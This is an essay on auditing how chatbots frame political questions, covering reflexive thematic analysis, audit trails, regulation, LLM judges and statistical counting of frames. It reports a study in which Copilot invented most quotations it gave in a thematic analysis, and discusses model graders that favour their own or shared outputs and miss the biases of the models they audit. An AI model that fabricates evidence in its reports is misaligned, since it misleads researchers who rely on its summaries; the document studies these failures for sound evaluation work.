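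That title slightly overstates the result if readers take it to mean that researchers' politics made no difference. Its authors write in City Journal that fewer than one in ten participants wanted stricter immigration laws, while half wanted looser ones. With so few researchers on one side, the study could easily miss a moderate effect. The participants were also estimating a number from data they had been given. Politics can influence more of the decisions when an analyst reads openly, chooses what to code and decides which patterns matter. No published experiment seems to have tested how much an analyst's politics affects a reflexive analysis.

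Readers also have political views, but they can agree about slant across party lines. Three political scientists showed 10,007 Americans pairs of answers on 30 political topics and asked them to compare the slant. The respondents made about 180,000 assessments of 24 models. They, including many Democrats, thought nearly all the models leaned left. One widely used model seemed to respondents to lean left on 24 of the 30 topics. When the researchers instructed models to be more neutral, respondents saw less slant and were, on average, more interested in using the model.

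Many Democrats agreed, which makes it harder to explain the result as Republican resentment. A second team could also check the verdict by recruiting another sample and showing it the same answers. But the respondents' judgements about the direction of the slant don't identify the frame that produced it. The neutrality instruction appears to have worked by making the models use more ambivalent words, and a model could add such words while keeping the same frame. So an audit of framing can't rely on agreement about slant to confirm its themes.

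### Two readings of Answer A

Two careful analysts with different politics can develop different themes from the same answer. The analyst developed the theme "disagreement is missing information" from Answer A, the invented immigration answer that cited studies and called for better data. Another analyst, who thinks officials and academics have taken too many decisions away from the public, might call the theme "experts displace voters".

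The text supports the rival theme well. Studies "find", estimates "vary" and data would "help settle" the matter, but no voter, party or parliament does anything. The remedy is more research, even though countries normally use politics to decide how many people to admit. The first theme is about why people disagree, but Answer A doesn't mention that anyone disagrees. The analyst inferred the disagreement from the conflicting evidence.

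The rival reading also depends on an inference, because Answer A mentions studies and data that might inform a decision but no experts making one. In the answer, "the country" still admits people, and a defender could say that voters would use the better data. The hedges "largely" and "help" leave some room for considerations other than evidence.

Close attention to the language doesn't settle the matter. *ChatGPT for President! Presupposed content in politicians versus GPT-generated texts* (Garassino, Brocca and Masia, 2025) studies presuppositions, which are pieces of information that a sentence treats as already known. Readers tend to examine these less closely than open claims. Definite descriptions are a common source. For example, Giorgia Meloni's promise to smash "the Euromonster" takes for granted that there is one. Answer A refers in the same way to "the tax balance", as if a single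 balance could sum up what immigrants contribute. The phrase "how many people the country should admit" also suggests that there is a right number. Both readings contain this presupposition, but on the first, nobody knows the number yet, while on the second, the answer treats a choice as something to discover.

The two themes imply different patterns in other answers. If the model displaces voters, elections, parliaments and public consent should rarely appear in the corpus, even in answers about who ought to decide. If it mainly treats disputes as gaps in knowledge, it could often mention parliament as the body that will decide once the evidence improves. The auditor could also ask the model whether immigration levels should go to a referendum. An answer that again recommended more research, without discussing the public's right to decide, would favour the rival theme.

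Sometimes the corpus supports both themes, and the auditor should then report both. The choice matters because the themes invite different responses. A developer may be proud that its model's answers call for more evidence, but probably won't welcome the finding that they leave out voters.

### What the remedies cost

In *Naturalistic Inquiry* (1985), Yvonna Lincoln and Egon Guba proposed that qualitative researchers keep an audit trail, modeled on a company's financial records. The trail includes the raw data, condensed notes, the developing categories and findings, notes on procedure, and material about the researcher's intentions. An outside examiner uses it to check whether the process was sound and whether the data support the findings.

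In a framing audit, the most useful items in the audit trail are often the ones analysts throw away, such as "economic effects", the cluster that failed as a theme. They show a second team which alternatives the analyst considered, but not those that never occurred to the analyst, so the trail for Answer A might not mention the voters at all. Some steps are also hard to reconstruct. *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* describes keeping each team's codings as an audit trail but acknowledges that summaries made with a language model's help may be hard to reproduce exactly.

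Keeping an audit trail takes time. Sharing it can also make the reflexive journal less useful, because an analyst who expects a company's lawyers to read every entry may write less candidly. One compromise is to give the full journal to an independent examiner and publish only the entries that explain a change in the analysis.

A positionality statement, such as the immigration analyst's note about having studied political theory, takes much less work. A second team can use it to look for likely blind spots, but nobody can calculate from it how much the themes would have differed under another analyst.

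An auditor can find out more by hiring a second analyst with opposing politics. This adds a moderate amount of work at this scale. Reading 480 answers of 300 words twice takes about 19 hours at 250 words a minute, although the coding would take much longer. The two analysts should develop their themes separately before they see each other's, because a joint analysis could hide the differences the auditor is looking for. Suitable people may be hard to recruit, judging by how few of the immigration researchers wanted stricter laws. They also have to be willing to change their minds about a text, or each will just argue for their own side.

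A cheaper option is Lakens's "red team", a group of critics whom researchers pay to look for flaws in a study before they carry it out. He set aside €8,000 for this in a €1.5 million project, originally for large quantitative studies. He now thinks his qualitative studies need it too, partly because he is annoyed by qualitative studies of science in which the researchers clearly wanted a particular result. A critic who criticises someone else's themes will probably find fewer alternatives than an analyst who analyses the answers from scratch, but will be quicker. Reflexive analysts can accept either arrangement, since Joy and colleagues recommend "critical friends" who notice what the analyst has missed.

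If disagreements remain, the auditor can publish them with the sentences that each reading relies on. For Answer A, this would take a page. The drawback is mainly for the people who commissioned the audit, because they wanted one conclusion and received two. Campaigners may also quote whichever reading suits them. Publishing both readings is still better than publishing a single theme that a hostile reader can discredit by checking the corpus.

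Fixing questions in advance also guards against an auditor dropping a topic or a model after seeing the results. In a registered report, a journal reviews and accepts the plan before the researchers know the results. The format is best known from experiments, but *A primer for choosing, designing and evaluating registered reports for qualitative methods* (Karhulahti, Branney and colleagues, 2023) adapts it to qualitative work. *Three steps to open science for qualitative research in psychology* (Branney and colleagues, 2023) discusses how researchers can preregister studies and share data in ways that suit a qualitative approach.

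A reflexive analyst can't register the themes in advance without giving up the method, but can register which models and questions to include, how to sample the answers, which comparison to make and what would count against it. This leaves the analyst somewhat less free to follow a surprise. If the answers turn out to be more interesting on a subject nobody planned to study, the analyst can still report that, labelled as a later idea.

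### What official audits require

The European Union's Digital Services Act requires very large online platforms and search engines to pay for an independent audit every year. The requirement applies to services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU once the European Commission has designated them, so whether it covers a chatbot depends on that decision. The auditors check whether the company has met its duties under the Act. The Act sets no standard for political framing, but it does require the company to assess systemic risks, including risks to civic discourse and elections. An analysis of how a service frames political questions could show that the company's assessment missed something.

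Reflexive thematic analysis could not be the whole audit. The auditor has to issue an opinion that is positive, positive with comments or negative. Under the Commission's 2024 rules, the auditor needs a reasonable level of assurance for its conclusions, which means high but not absolute. It also has to explain its sampling and set thresholds for how large a failing must be to affect the result. Reflexive thematic analysis has no such threshold and no way to estimate the risk of a wrong conclusion. The Act also requires auditors to have "proven objectivity", which is hard to reconcile with a method that rejects the ideal of an objective analyst. An auditor could use the method to discover a possible failing, then test for it on a proper sample with criteria that a second team could apply.

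In the United States, an executive order of July 2025 required federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles, truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. Under the neutrality principle, developers may not intentionally build partisan judgements into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. The Office of Management and Budget issued guidance in December 2025 that relied heavily on vendor documents, such as usage policies and model descriptions, and did not prescribe a single test of political bias.

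These rules leave more room for a reflexive analysis, which a vendor or agency could include among its evaluations. It would help spot a partisan frame in answers that take no side. But it can't show that the developer intended the frame, since the same words could come from the training text or an unintended effect of post-training. The order also provides for vendors to pay for removing a model if an agency ends the contract because the vendor broke these terms. A vendor facing that cost would commission a second analysis, and an agency that had relied on one person's reading would have little evidence to dispute it.

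## Can a language model do the interpreting?

A language model could read in minutes a corpus that would take a person days. It could also read hundreds of thousands of answers that nobody would otherwise look at, and might notice a frame that appears in one answer in ten thousand. Another team could later send the same instructions to the same model, whereas a human analyst can't return to the state of mind in which they first read the corpus. These advantages appeal to auditors, who struggle with scale and reproducibility. Braun and Clarke think researchers should refuse to use language models for interpretation, at least in reflexive work.

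### The refusal and its three grounds

In December 2025, Braun and Clarke, with Tanisha Jowsey, Deborah Lupton and Michelle Fine, published the open letter *We Reject the Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence for Reflexive Qualitative Research*. Its signatories are 419 experienced qualitative researchers from 32 countries.

The letter's signatories argue first that generative AI cannot make meaning, because it predicts text statistically without understanding the world or the language. Since reflexive analysis consists of making meaning, they consider AI inappropriate in every phase, including initial coding. Second, they argue that qualitative research should remain a human practice. Third, they object to the harm that AI does to the environment and to the workers who filter toxic content for it. They describe this last objection as more ethical than methodological, but connected to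 the other two.

Part of the first ground holds even if models understand text perfectly well. A model will write a note about its position if asked, but the note is weak evidence of what shaped its reading. An auditor therefore has no good way to hold a model to the standard of reflexivity.

The second ground is stronger for interviews than for audits. A patient who describes an illness to a researcher may reasonably expect a person to think about it, but an audit of chatbot answers has no such participant. The third ground applies to the whole project, since auditing chatbots requires running them, though having a model read the answers adds to the harm.

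### The replies

*Qualitative Inquiry*, which published the letter, has since published several replies. In *Beyond Binary Positions*, Friese, Nguyen-Trung and colleagues (2026) argue that rejecting AI entirely would isolate qualitative research from wider developments. They think AI can legitimately support a reflexive analysis if the researcher keeps close control, and they compare it to existing software for qualitative analysis. That comparison is less reassuring than it sounds, because Eileen Joy found that even in NVivo, which doesn't propose interpretations, the hierarchy made some connections hard to see.

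Greenhalgh (2026), in *Reflexive Qualitative Research and Generative AI*, accepts the letter's concerns about meaning, reflexivity, bias and environmental harm but denies that they justify a complete ban. Greenhalgh instead proposes asking who has the authority to decide what the data mean, and distinguishes AI-led from human-led analysis.

In *Should Generative AI be Used in Reflexive Qualitative Research?*, Ibrahim, Nelson and Voyer object that "generative AI" covers more than one method, including open models that researchers can configure themselves. They propose "technological reflexivity", in which researchers examine how the tool and their own use of it shape the analysis. An open model would make the analysis easier to repeat, but even a complete record of the training text wouldn't explain why the model assigned one code rather than another.

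De Paoli (2025) replies in *Can machines perform a qualitative data analysis?* that the letter relies on philosophical assumptions where it needs evidence. De Paoli asks instead whether a person and a model together can produce an analysis close enough to a human analyst's, much as Alan Turing replaced the question of whether machines can think with a test of whether their answers could pass for a person's.

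It is hard to decide which human analyst to compare a model with. If two careful people can develop different themes from the same texts, how closely the model matches one of them doesn't prove whether its analysis is good or bad. Experiments can more easily settle simpler questions, such as whether a model quotes accurately and reads the whole corpus.

### Experiments with interviews

For *Frankenstein, thematic analysis and generative artificial intelligence* (2025), Jowsey, Stapleton and colleagues gave Microsoft Copilot five health research datasets that people had already analysed in published papers. They used a single prompt to request a complete thematic analysis with four to eight themes, supporting quotations and an account of the process, within 800 words. They ran the prompt three times on each dataset in September 2024 and assessed only the first output.

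Copilot took between one and about two minutes each time. On average, 58 per cent of the quotations it gave for each dataset were not in the data. It took most of its material from the first two or three pages, although some datasets were more than 150 pages long. The team also could not trace an average of 15 per cent of the quotations in the papers by human researchers. That figure may overstate the researchers' errors, because one paper's researchers had released only 15 of their 54 interviews.

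De Paoli blames the design of the experiment. The team gave Copilot each dataset all at once, asked for every phase in one prompt and didn't refine the procedure after seeing the results, although it had piloted the wording. De Paoli used GPT-4o to reanalyse one of the five datasets, interviews about parents with traits of borderline personality disorder. The model coded one interview at a time, then merged duplicate codes and grouped the remaining codes into themes.

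Of the eight quotations Copilot had given from this dataset, seven were fabricated and one was altered. De Paoli checked 21 of the new system's 273 quotations and found all of them in the interviews, though four were missing words. In another example in the paper, the model had joined two separate statements without marking the gap. An auditor can catch both faults by having a program search the archived answers for each quotation. Because De Paoli changed both the model and the procedure, the comparison doesn't show which change improved the quotations.

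The themes improved less than the quotations. The original researchers reported that some parents coped by keeping up a façade. De Paoli matched this with a theme called "Coping Mechanisms and Strategies", which is a domain summary and loses the original idea. De Paoli doesn't claim that the system did better than the original researchers.

A more recent experiment found a similar weakness. Markelius, Dogan and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human and LLM-Generated Thematic Analysis in HRI for Vulnerable Populations*, used interviews with 31 disabled students who had tried a robot and a smart speaker as sources of support. A researcher with expertise in disability did a reflexive thematic analysis of the interviews. Claude Sonnet 4.6 received background information about the study and worked through the same six phases one at a time.

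Markelius and colleagues measured how similarly the human and model analyses grouped the students' remarks, on a scale where 0 means chance and 1 means identical groups. Themes scored 0.23. The model had no counterpart to the human theme "power dynamics" and spread that theme's extracts fairly evenly over three of its own. But the study had only one human analyst, so it can't show whether a second person would have matched the first more closely than the model did.

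The model also softened some of the language. One student worried that robots might pick up "sexism, racism, and ableism", and the model coded this as concern about "bias and discrimination". Losing the original wording would be serious in a political audit. If an answer refers to an "occupation" and the model codes it as "conflict", an analyst who sees only the code will miss the frame.

Another of the researchers' criticisms is less convincing. A student said that the robot listened, but that it would be great if it could "actually help me with something, maybe help me write an essay". The human code was "sense of being listened to" and the model's was "robot useful for practical tasks like emailing". The researchers wrote that the model had erased the student's main concern. The model did change the essay to an email, but the student does seem to be asking for practical help.

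An analysis can fall short of being reflexive even when a person is in charge. In *DeTAILS*, Sharma, Cochrane and Wallace (2025) describe a program they built, in which a language model suggests codes and themes and the researcher edits them. They had hoped to support reflexive analysis, but the Reddit datasets were so large that they used an editable codebook, and they concluded that the result was closer to codebook analysis. Eighteen qualitative researchers tried the program and reported that it sped up their work.

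The researchers' final codes and themes were close to the model's suggestions. The suggestions may have been good, or the researchers may have accepted them without enough scrutiny. Sharma and colleagues saw signs of insufficient scrutiny, since novices sometimes trusted fluent output too much. The researchers also tended to direct their reflexive effort at checking the model rather than questioning their own assumptions.

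Developers have released stronger models since these experiments, so the error rates are probably out of date. Fabricated quotations are the easiest fault to fix. It is harder to know whether newer models would find "power dynamics", because the speakers may never have named that idea.

### When a model reads models

All of these experiments used text written by people. In an audit, a language model would read what another model had written, or even what it had written itself, as ChatGPT did when it helped code the financial emails.

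A language model acting as a judge may favour its own answers, but the evidence for this depends heavily on how researchers test for it. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) repeated four well-known experiments with an extra control, which replaced the judge's own wrong answer with a different model's wrong answer. If the judge prefers both kinds of wrong answer equally often, the cause is probably uncertainty rather than favouritism. On average, this uncertainty accounted for about 90 per cent of the apparent favouritism.

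Models still seem to be biased when they judge their own work, though the direction varies. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026) tested 20 models on pairs of answers of equal quality. Eight favoured their own answers, nine marked them down, and three did neither to a measurable extent. *PRIMEAPE* (2026) also found that most judges preferred answers from their own model family more than human raters did, even after comparison with unrelated judges. Auditors should avoid letting a model judge its own family. *Poli-Bias* (2026), a test of how models treat different countries, did this by using Claude as the judge and leaving Anthropic's other models out of the test.

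A preference that models share is harder to avoid than a model's preference for its own text. Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, reanalysed an experiment in which five models chose between a person's and a model's description of the same item. Each model chose GPT-4's product descriptions between 77 and 95 per cent of the time, while human judges chose them 36 per cent of the time. The models' extra preference for their own text was 1.9 percentage points, which is within the margin of error. Using a judge from another company would therefore have done little to correct the bias in that experiment.

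These experiments measure preference rather than interpretation, but a similar problem could affect how models read political answers. Suppose a chatbot's answers assume that there is a correct number of immigrants and that research can find it. A second model, trained on much the same text and rewarded for similar answers, may not recognize this as an assumption and might code the answers as "balanced and evidence-based." Human analysts also have blind spots, as when the immigration analyst overlooked the voters, but the particular risk with a model is that it will miss the same things as the model it is auditing.

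No published study appears to have directly tested whether a language model can do the interpreting. An auditor could test this by asking people with different politics to identify assumptions in a set of model answers and a set of newspaper articles, then having a language model look for assumptions in the same texts. If the model finds the assumptions in the articles much more often than equally obvious ones in the answers, it is poorly suited to this audit.

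Adding models helps less than adding people. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts from three companies' models on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. The correlation among human forecasters is typically between 0.1 and 0.3. By the formula for answers that share a source, three such models count as about 1.2 independent readers, and three people count as 1.9 to 2.5. These figures come from forecasting, so they are only a rough guide to interpretation. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models made more similar errors, so an auditor who picks the three best models may get three very similar readers.

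Disagreement between models can reveal a bias that only some of them have, but *M-GATE* (2026), a translation benchmark with three model judges, points out that comparing judges can't detect a bias they all share. *PoliticsBench* offers a possible political example. It used three judges from different parts of the political range it had observed among models, and they agreed closely, with kappas between 0.84 and 0.91. Yet they didn't place a response written to be balanced at the centre of the scale. Either the judges shared a skewed idea of the centre or the response wasn't as balanced as intended, and their agreement can't show which.

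### Two graders and two ideas of fairness

Anthropic's political bias test compares a model's replies to paired requests from opposing sides. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded the replies. As a check, Anthropic also had OpenAI's GPT-5 grade a subsample of 250 prompts.

The two graders differed most over Llama 4, so Anthropic's staff read the replies to find out why. In some pairs, one reply sounded helpful and neutral but did little more than acknowledge that the issue was complex and disputed. In others, both replies were helpful, but one made a clearer and more persuasive case, with better evidence. GPT-5 sometimes rated such pairs as even-handed, while Claude did not.

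Suppose one user asks for the case for a rent cap and another asks for the case against. The first receives three paragraphs with figures, and the second receives a polite note that housing policy is complicated. A grader that checks for neutral language could pass this pair, but one that compares how much help each user received would fail it. Most people would probably agree with the second grader. The graders would disagree because they define "even-handed" differently, not because either misread the replies.

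Claude's stricter standard also resembles Anthropic's published aims for Claude. A company that trains both the grader and one of the models under test may end up measuring how well the model meets the company's own idea of fairness. An auditor should state that idea openly and defend it, even if it is a good one. Part of the disagreement could also be technical, because Anthropic couldn't set exactly the same threshold for both graders. The Claude grader used the probabilities behind its verdict, while the GPT-5 grader used only its written verdict.

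Anthropic discovered these two meanings of "even-handed" because people reread the replies that the graders disagreed on. They wouldn't have found them from the average scores alone.

### Repeatable and valid readings

If a model codes Answer A as "balanced" in 50 runs out of 50, its reading is stable, but stability is the weakest of Krippendorff's three kinds of evidence of reliability. The identical runs are not evidence that the reading is valid. For an audit, a reading is valid if the words of the answer support it and readers with different politics can see it once somebody points it out.

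*Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) cites a study in which two small models gave highly repeatable scores that correlated only weakly with those of a human panel. An otherwise consistent model can also change its verdict when an irrelevant detail changes. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) found that even one of its stronger judges reversed 14.7 per cent of its verdicts when the two answers appeared in the opposite order.

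*Poli-Bias* used several checks that an auditor of framing could adopt. It had a second model from another family rescore every pair of responses, hid country names from the judge, and had two people rate 50 pairs without seeing the judge's scores. The model rankings held up, and the human ratings agreed reasonably well with the judge's. But the human check covered only the five kinds of bias that the researchers had already defined, so it couldn't address the main risk in an audit of framing, which is missing a kind of bias that neither the researchers nor the judge had thought of.

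### Replacing the analyst or challenging the analyst

A model replaces the analyst when it develops the codes and themes and a person approves them. If the model misses an assumption in the answers, the person may miss it too, however carefully they check what the model reported.

After developing themes from their own reading, an analyst can also use a model to look for counterexamples. For the theme "disagreement is missing information", the analyst could ask a model to search every answer, including thousands that nobody has read, for passages that describe people disagreeing because they want different things. The analyst then reads each passage in context. Dismissing a false match takes about a minute, and the analyst is no worse off if the model misses a passage than if they hadn't run the search.

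If the model found no passages that contradict the theme, that would be weak evidence for the theme. The analyst can find out how weak by adding ten passages that plainly contradict it and counting how many the model finds.

Ibrahim and colleagues recommend this kind of search for negative cases and suggest asking for alternative readings. For Answer A, a model might return "experts displace voters", which the first analyst had missed. But a model will nearly always produce a rival reading on request, so getting one doesn't count against the original theme. The analyst has to go back to the text and decide which reading the text supports better.

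Disagreement with a model can prompt useful reflection. Goh (2026), in *Qualitative researchers' AI rejection is based on identity, not reason*, describes a study of 371 classroom discussion transcripts. The AI accepted a pupil's personal anecdote as evidence for an argument, while the human analysts dismissed it. This made the researchers reconsider what they counted as reasoning. Goh runs a company that sells AI for qualitative research and has a commercial interest in such stories, but this one resembles what happened when a colleague questioned the immigration analyst's code.

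An analyst should write down their own codes and themes before seeing any model output, because the researchers who used DeTAILS stayed close to its suggestions. The reflexive journal can then record each challenge from the model's output and whether it changed the analysis, and the audit trail should include the prompts and replies.

Braun and Clarke would still object, because the letter rules out generative AI in every phase. Their first objection is weaker here, since the model only suggests where to look and a person does the interpreting. An auditor who uses a model this way can reasonably defend the choice, but should say in the report that it departs from the position of the method's founders.

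## How can themes be turned into measurements?

Once an analyst has found a theme, readers will want to know how common it is and whether one model uses it more than another. Researchers already have several ways of counting what model answers contain, which differ mainly in what someone has to decide before counting starts.

### Frames from a ready-made list

Nadeem, Dras and Naseem (2025), in *Framing Political Bias in Multilingual LLMs Across Pakistani Languages*, used a codebook that already existed. In 2014 the political scientist Amber Boydstun and colleagues had drawn up 15 categories of frame for policy issues, including economics, morality, health and safety, and cultural identity. Nadeem and colleagues had four models write news headlines on 11 topics, such as blasphemy laws and the death penalty, in five Pakistani languages. They asked for 1,000 headlines in favour and 1,000 against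 for each topic and language, roughly 440,000 in all. GPT-3.5 then assigned each headline one or more of the 15 frames. The score is a share:

frame ratio = headlines with the frame / all headlines for that topic and side

The prompt set which side each model argued, so the ratio could vary only with how the model argued it. On the death penalty, Claude and Gemini relied on moral arguments, while GPT-4 and DeepSeek favoured policy arguments.

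Boydstun's categories aren't tied to any one issue, so an auditor can use them to compare answers about schools with answers about abortion. But they are broad, and both of the invented immigration answers would count as economic because both mention wages. The theme "economic effects" failed for the same reason. The list also has no category for why people disagree.

The classifier is another weakness. Nadeem and colleagues report that people checked its work on a 20 per cent sample, but elsewhere they give the size of their 20 per cent sample as 2,200 headlines, which is about half of one per cent of the total.

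### Arguments that keep coming back

In *LLM Tropes*, Wright, Arora and colleagues (2024) used a program to find the patterns, to avoid relying on a fixed list. They gave six open models the 62 propositions of the Political Compass Test, each in 420 prompt variations (21 stated identities combined with 20 instructions). They collected 156,240 answers, about 70,000 of them open-ended.

Wright and colleagues used a program to split the open answers into sentences, convert each sentence into a list of numbers, and group sentences whose numbers were close together. They kept groups of at least ten sentences and labelled each group with its most central sentence. A language model then discarded groups that gave no reason for a position. This left 584 "tropes", such as "A just society ensures equal opportunities for all".

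Most tropes came from at least two models. On propositions about social values, 32 tropes appeared whether the prompt described a far-left, far-right or mainstream person. Wright and colleagues conclude that stance scores can hide similarities in how models argue. They are probably right, but the program grouped supporting and opposing answers separately, so a trope shared by left-wing and right-wing identities comes from answers that took the same side of a proposition.

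The researchers chose the unit (a sentence), how close two sentences had to be to be grouped, and how many made a group, though they didn't choose the tropes in advance. They acknowledge that the results are sensitive to such settings. The filters removed 95 per cent of about 570,000 sentences. "Estimates of the tax balance vary" and "Better data would help settle the matter" express the same idea in different words, so the program might well have put them in different groups or dropped both. It also left out answers that took neither side, where framing is easiest to miss. Newer systems have long since overtaken the small models tested, so the study is now more useful for its method than for its results.

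### Which side an answer takes

*Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues, 2026) counts stances in model-written texts, using a version of IssueBench adapted to Sweden's September 2026 election. It combines 107 political issues, mostly from Swedish voting-advice websites, with 77 writing tasks and three wordings (neutral, favourable and unfavourable). Six models each received all 24,717 prompts once, at temperature zero, producing about 148,000 texts.

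Gemini 2.5 Flash sorted the texts into the five stance classes of IssueBench, plus refusals. In response to neutral prompts, most of GPT's texts were neutral or ambivalent on 77 of the 107 issues. Most of Grok's were wholly in favour on 50 issues, and most of DeepSeek's on 38. No model's texts were mostly opposed to any proposal. However, the paper's English example of a neutral prompt is a request for an essay "on why Sweden should adopt the Euro", which calls for only one side of the argument.

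Bruinsma and colleagues then turned the classes into numbers, from +2 (wholly in favour) to −2 (wholly against), and averaged them for each issue. GPT's averages were the furthest from those of the other models, which fits its tendency to produce neutral texts. Grok's averages differed from the others' on particular topics, such as migration, crime and gender. Grok scored 1.22 on requiring health and education staff to report undocumented migrants, while the other five models averaged −0.03. It scored −0.46 on introducing a third legal gender, compared with their average of 0.83.

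They also measured each model's average distance from Sweden's eight parliamentary parties. The Social Democrats were nearest to all six models, but no difference between parties was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026) summarises this as the models usually being in the middle of Swedish politics. That is hard to establish with this scale, because parties could score only −2, −1, 1 or 2. A model that wrote only neutral texts would score 0 and be nearest to whichever party gave the mildest answers, whatever that party's politics. As the paper notes, an average near zero can also come from texts for and against cancelling each other out.

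Röttger and colleagues found with the original IssueBench that all ten models they tested agreed more with Democratic than with Republican voters on a subset of issues. Counting stances makes such comparisons possible because the categories are the same everywhere. But Bruinsma and colleagues point out that a text in favour of harsher sentences may emphasise victims, public order or the authority of the state. All three versions would get the same label. Two people are due to check the classifier on 540 texts but hadn't finished when the paper appeared.

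### The companies' own scores

OpenAI scores ChatGPT's answers on five axes: whether the answer dismisses the user's view, amplifies the user's political language, presents political opinions as ChatGPT's own, covers one side more than another, or declines a political question without good reason. The test has about 500 questions, five on each of 100 topics, with wording that ranges from strongly liberal to strongly conservative. GPT-5 grades every answer from 0 to 1, where 1 is very biased.

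In October 2025, o3's worst score was 0.138 and GPT-4o's was 0.107. The GPT-5 models scored about 30 per cent lower than their predecessors. Strongly worded liberal questions made the models less objective than strongly worded conservative ones did. OpenAI doesn't appear to have published newer figures on these axes.

OpenAI also estimates that fewer than 0.01 per cent of all ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias. The company acknowledges that most people aren't asking about politics, so the figure is a poor measure of bias in answers to political questions.

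Anthropic compares a model's replies to 1,350 pairs of opposing requests on 150 topics. A grader checks whether the two replies are equally helpful, whether they acknowledge opposing views, and whether the model refused. In November 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro was even-handed in 97 per cent of pairs, Grok 4 in 96, Claude Opus 4.1 in 95, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 94, GPT-5 in 89 and Llama 4 in 66. Anthropic treats the differences among the top four as too small to matter.

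All these companies have since released newer models. In its system card for Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic reported that the model was substantially more likely than Opus 4.7 to acknowledge opposing perspectives in political discussions. In July 2026, Anthropic described Claude Opus 5 as comparable to Opus 4.8 on its tests of bias and integrity.

The paired method has an advantage for political audits because the grader compares two replies and doesn't need to know what a neutral one would look like. But it can miss a frame that both replies share. A model that argues equally well for and against public health insurance passes, even if both arguments are entirely about cost. OpenAI's axis for lopsided coverage could also miss this, since both sides are present.

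### From a theme to a rule

Before auditors can count a frame that no existing list includes, they have to find it. Kunjar, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Computational frame analysis revisited*, did this with American news about the 2022 mpox epidemic. Two of them read 100 articles and developed seven frames through thematic analysis, though not the reflexive kind. They described each frame by Entman's four functions, coded 100 articles with the resulting codebook, and tested how well several language models could do the same.

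An audit of model answers could follow a similar sequence, with a reflexive analysis at the start and an experiment at the end:

| Stage | What the auditor does | What the auditor can then claim |
|---|---|---|
| Reading | analyses a small corpus reflexively | these answers support this reading, as the quoted sentences show |
| Rule | writes a codebook entry from the theme | this is what the audit will count |
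| Agreement | gives the rule and fresh answers to coders who didn't write it | other people can apply the rule in much the same way |
| Counting | counts by hand, or with a grader checked against people | the code occurs at about this rate in each model's answers to questions of this kind |
| Counterfactual test | changes one feature of the prompts | this feature raises or lowers the rate |

Take the theme "disagreement is missing information", which came from Answer A. The auditor's first attempt at a rule might be "the answer attributes disagreement to incomplete evidence". Answer A would fail this test, because the disagreement was the analyst's inference. A rule that includes Answer A has to be worded differently:

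This code applies if the answer makes a decision depend on facts that are missing, uncertain or mixed, and presents better evidence as a way to settle or narrow the question. It does not apply if the answer only cites a study or reports a fact as one group's reason for wanting something. For example, the code covers "Better data on housing and local services would help settle how many people the country should admit," but not "Employers say they need staff they cannot find locally."

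This measure is close to the theme but not identical to it, so the auditor should report the count in the rule's own words, not as the percentage of answers in which a model "sees disagreement as ignorance".

### Can other people apply it?

As in any comparison of models, the coders should be outsiders who differ in their politics and don't know which model wrote which answer. They code fresh answers, and the auditor reports their agreement for each model separately.

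In the mpox study, average kappa was 0.57 in the first round of coding and 0.84 in the second, after the two coders had discussed their disagreements. The coders had written the codebook themselves, so an outsider might not have reached 0.84. Agreement also varied widely between frames. In the first round, kappa was 0.74 for a frame about racial disparities and 0.39 for one about international relations. An auditor should expect that some themes won't become workable rules.

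If the coders' discussion leads to a better rule, the auditor has to test it on answers they haven't discussed. If the coders still can't agree, the auditor shouldn't count the code. The theme can stay in the report as an interpretation, with its extracts, because low agreement shows only that this rule doesn't work.

### How large is the gap?

Suppose the coders do agree. The auditor puts 20 immigration questions to each of two models, five times each, and the coders apply the rule to all 200 answers. They find the code in 62 of Model A's 100 answers and 41 of Model B's. (All the figures in this example are invented.)

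The gap is 21 percentage points. If every answer were an independent observation, the usual 95 per cent margin of error would be:

1.96 × √(0.62 × 0.38 / 100 + 0.41 × 0.59 / 100) = 0.135

The interval would run from about 7 to 35 points, and the auditor could report with some confidence that Model A uses the frame more.

But answers to the same question resemble each other. If the similarity within a question is 0.5, the design effect is 1 + (5 − 1) × 0.5, or 3. The variance triples, so the margin grows by a factor of the square root of 3, to 23.5 points. The interval now runs from about −3 to 45 points. The auditor can still report that the code was more common in Model A's answers in this sample, but can't rule out that on other immigration questions it would be equally common in both models' answers, or slightly more common in Model B's.

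This calculation treats the two sets of answers as independent, but both models answered the same 20 questions, and some questions probably invite talk of evidence from any model. The auditor can allow for this by calculating the gap for each question and then averaging the gaps. If the two models' rates have a correlation of 0.7 across questions, the interval narrows to about 8 to 34. An auditor who hasn't collected any answers yet could instead use 50 questions with two answers each, which would take the same amount of reading and give an interval of about 4 to 38 even if the two sets are treated as independent.

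Collecting more answers to the same questions helps much less. With 10,000 answers from each model to these 20 questions, the lower end of the unpaired interval would still be just below zero.

### Counting with a machine

People can code 200 answers by hand, but for 20,000 the auditor will probably want a language model to apply the rule. The auditor can check the model against the 200 hand-coded answers, and has to do so separately for each code. In the mpox study, Claude Sonnet 4 had the best overall agreement with the human labels, a kappa of 0.63. Its kappa on individual frames ranged from 0.95 for racial disparities to 0.42 for a frame about how strongly to respond to the epidemic. The two smaller open models tended to find frames that weren't there. Those models are now dated, and a current one may do better, but an auditor would have to test it on each new code to find out.

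The check also has to cover each audited model separately. Suppose the true rates are 62 per cent for Model A and 41 per cent for Model B, and the grader catches 90 per cent of the answers that fit the rule but wrongly flags 10 per cent of those that don't. It will report about 60 and 43 per cent, which shrinks the gap from 21 points to 17. That error is tolerable, and the auditor can correct for it. But if something in Model B's style leads the grader to wrongly flag 30 per cent of its other answers, Model B's reported rate rises to 55 per cent and the gap falls to 5 points, though the grader's overall accuracy could still look respectable.

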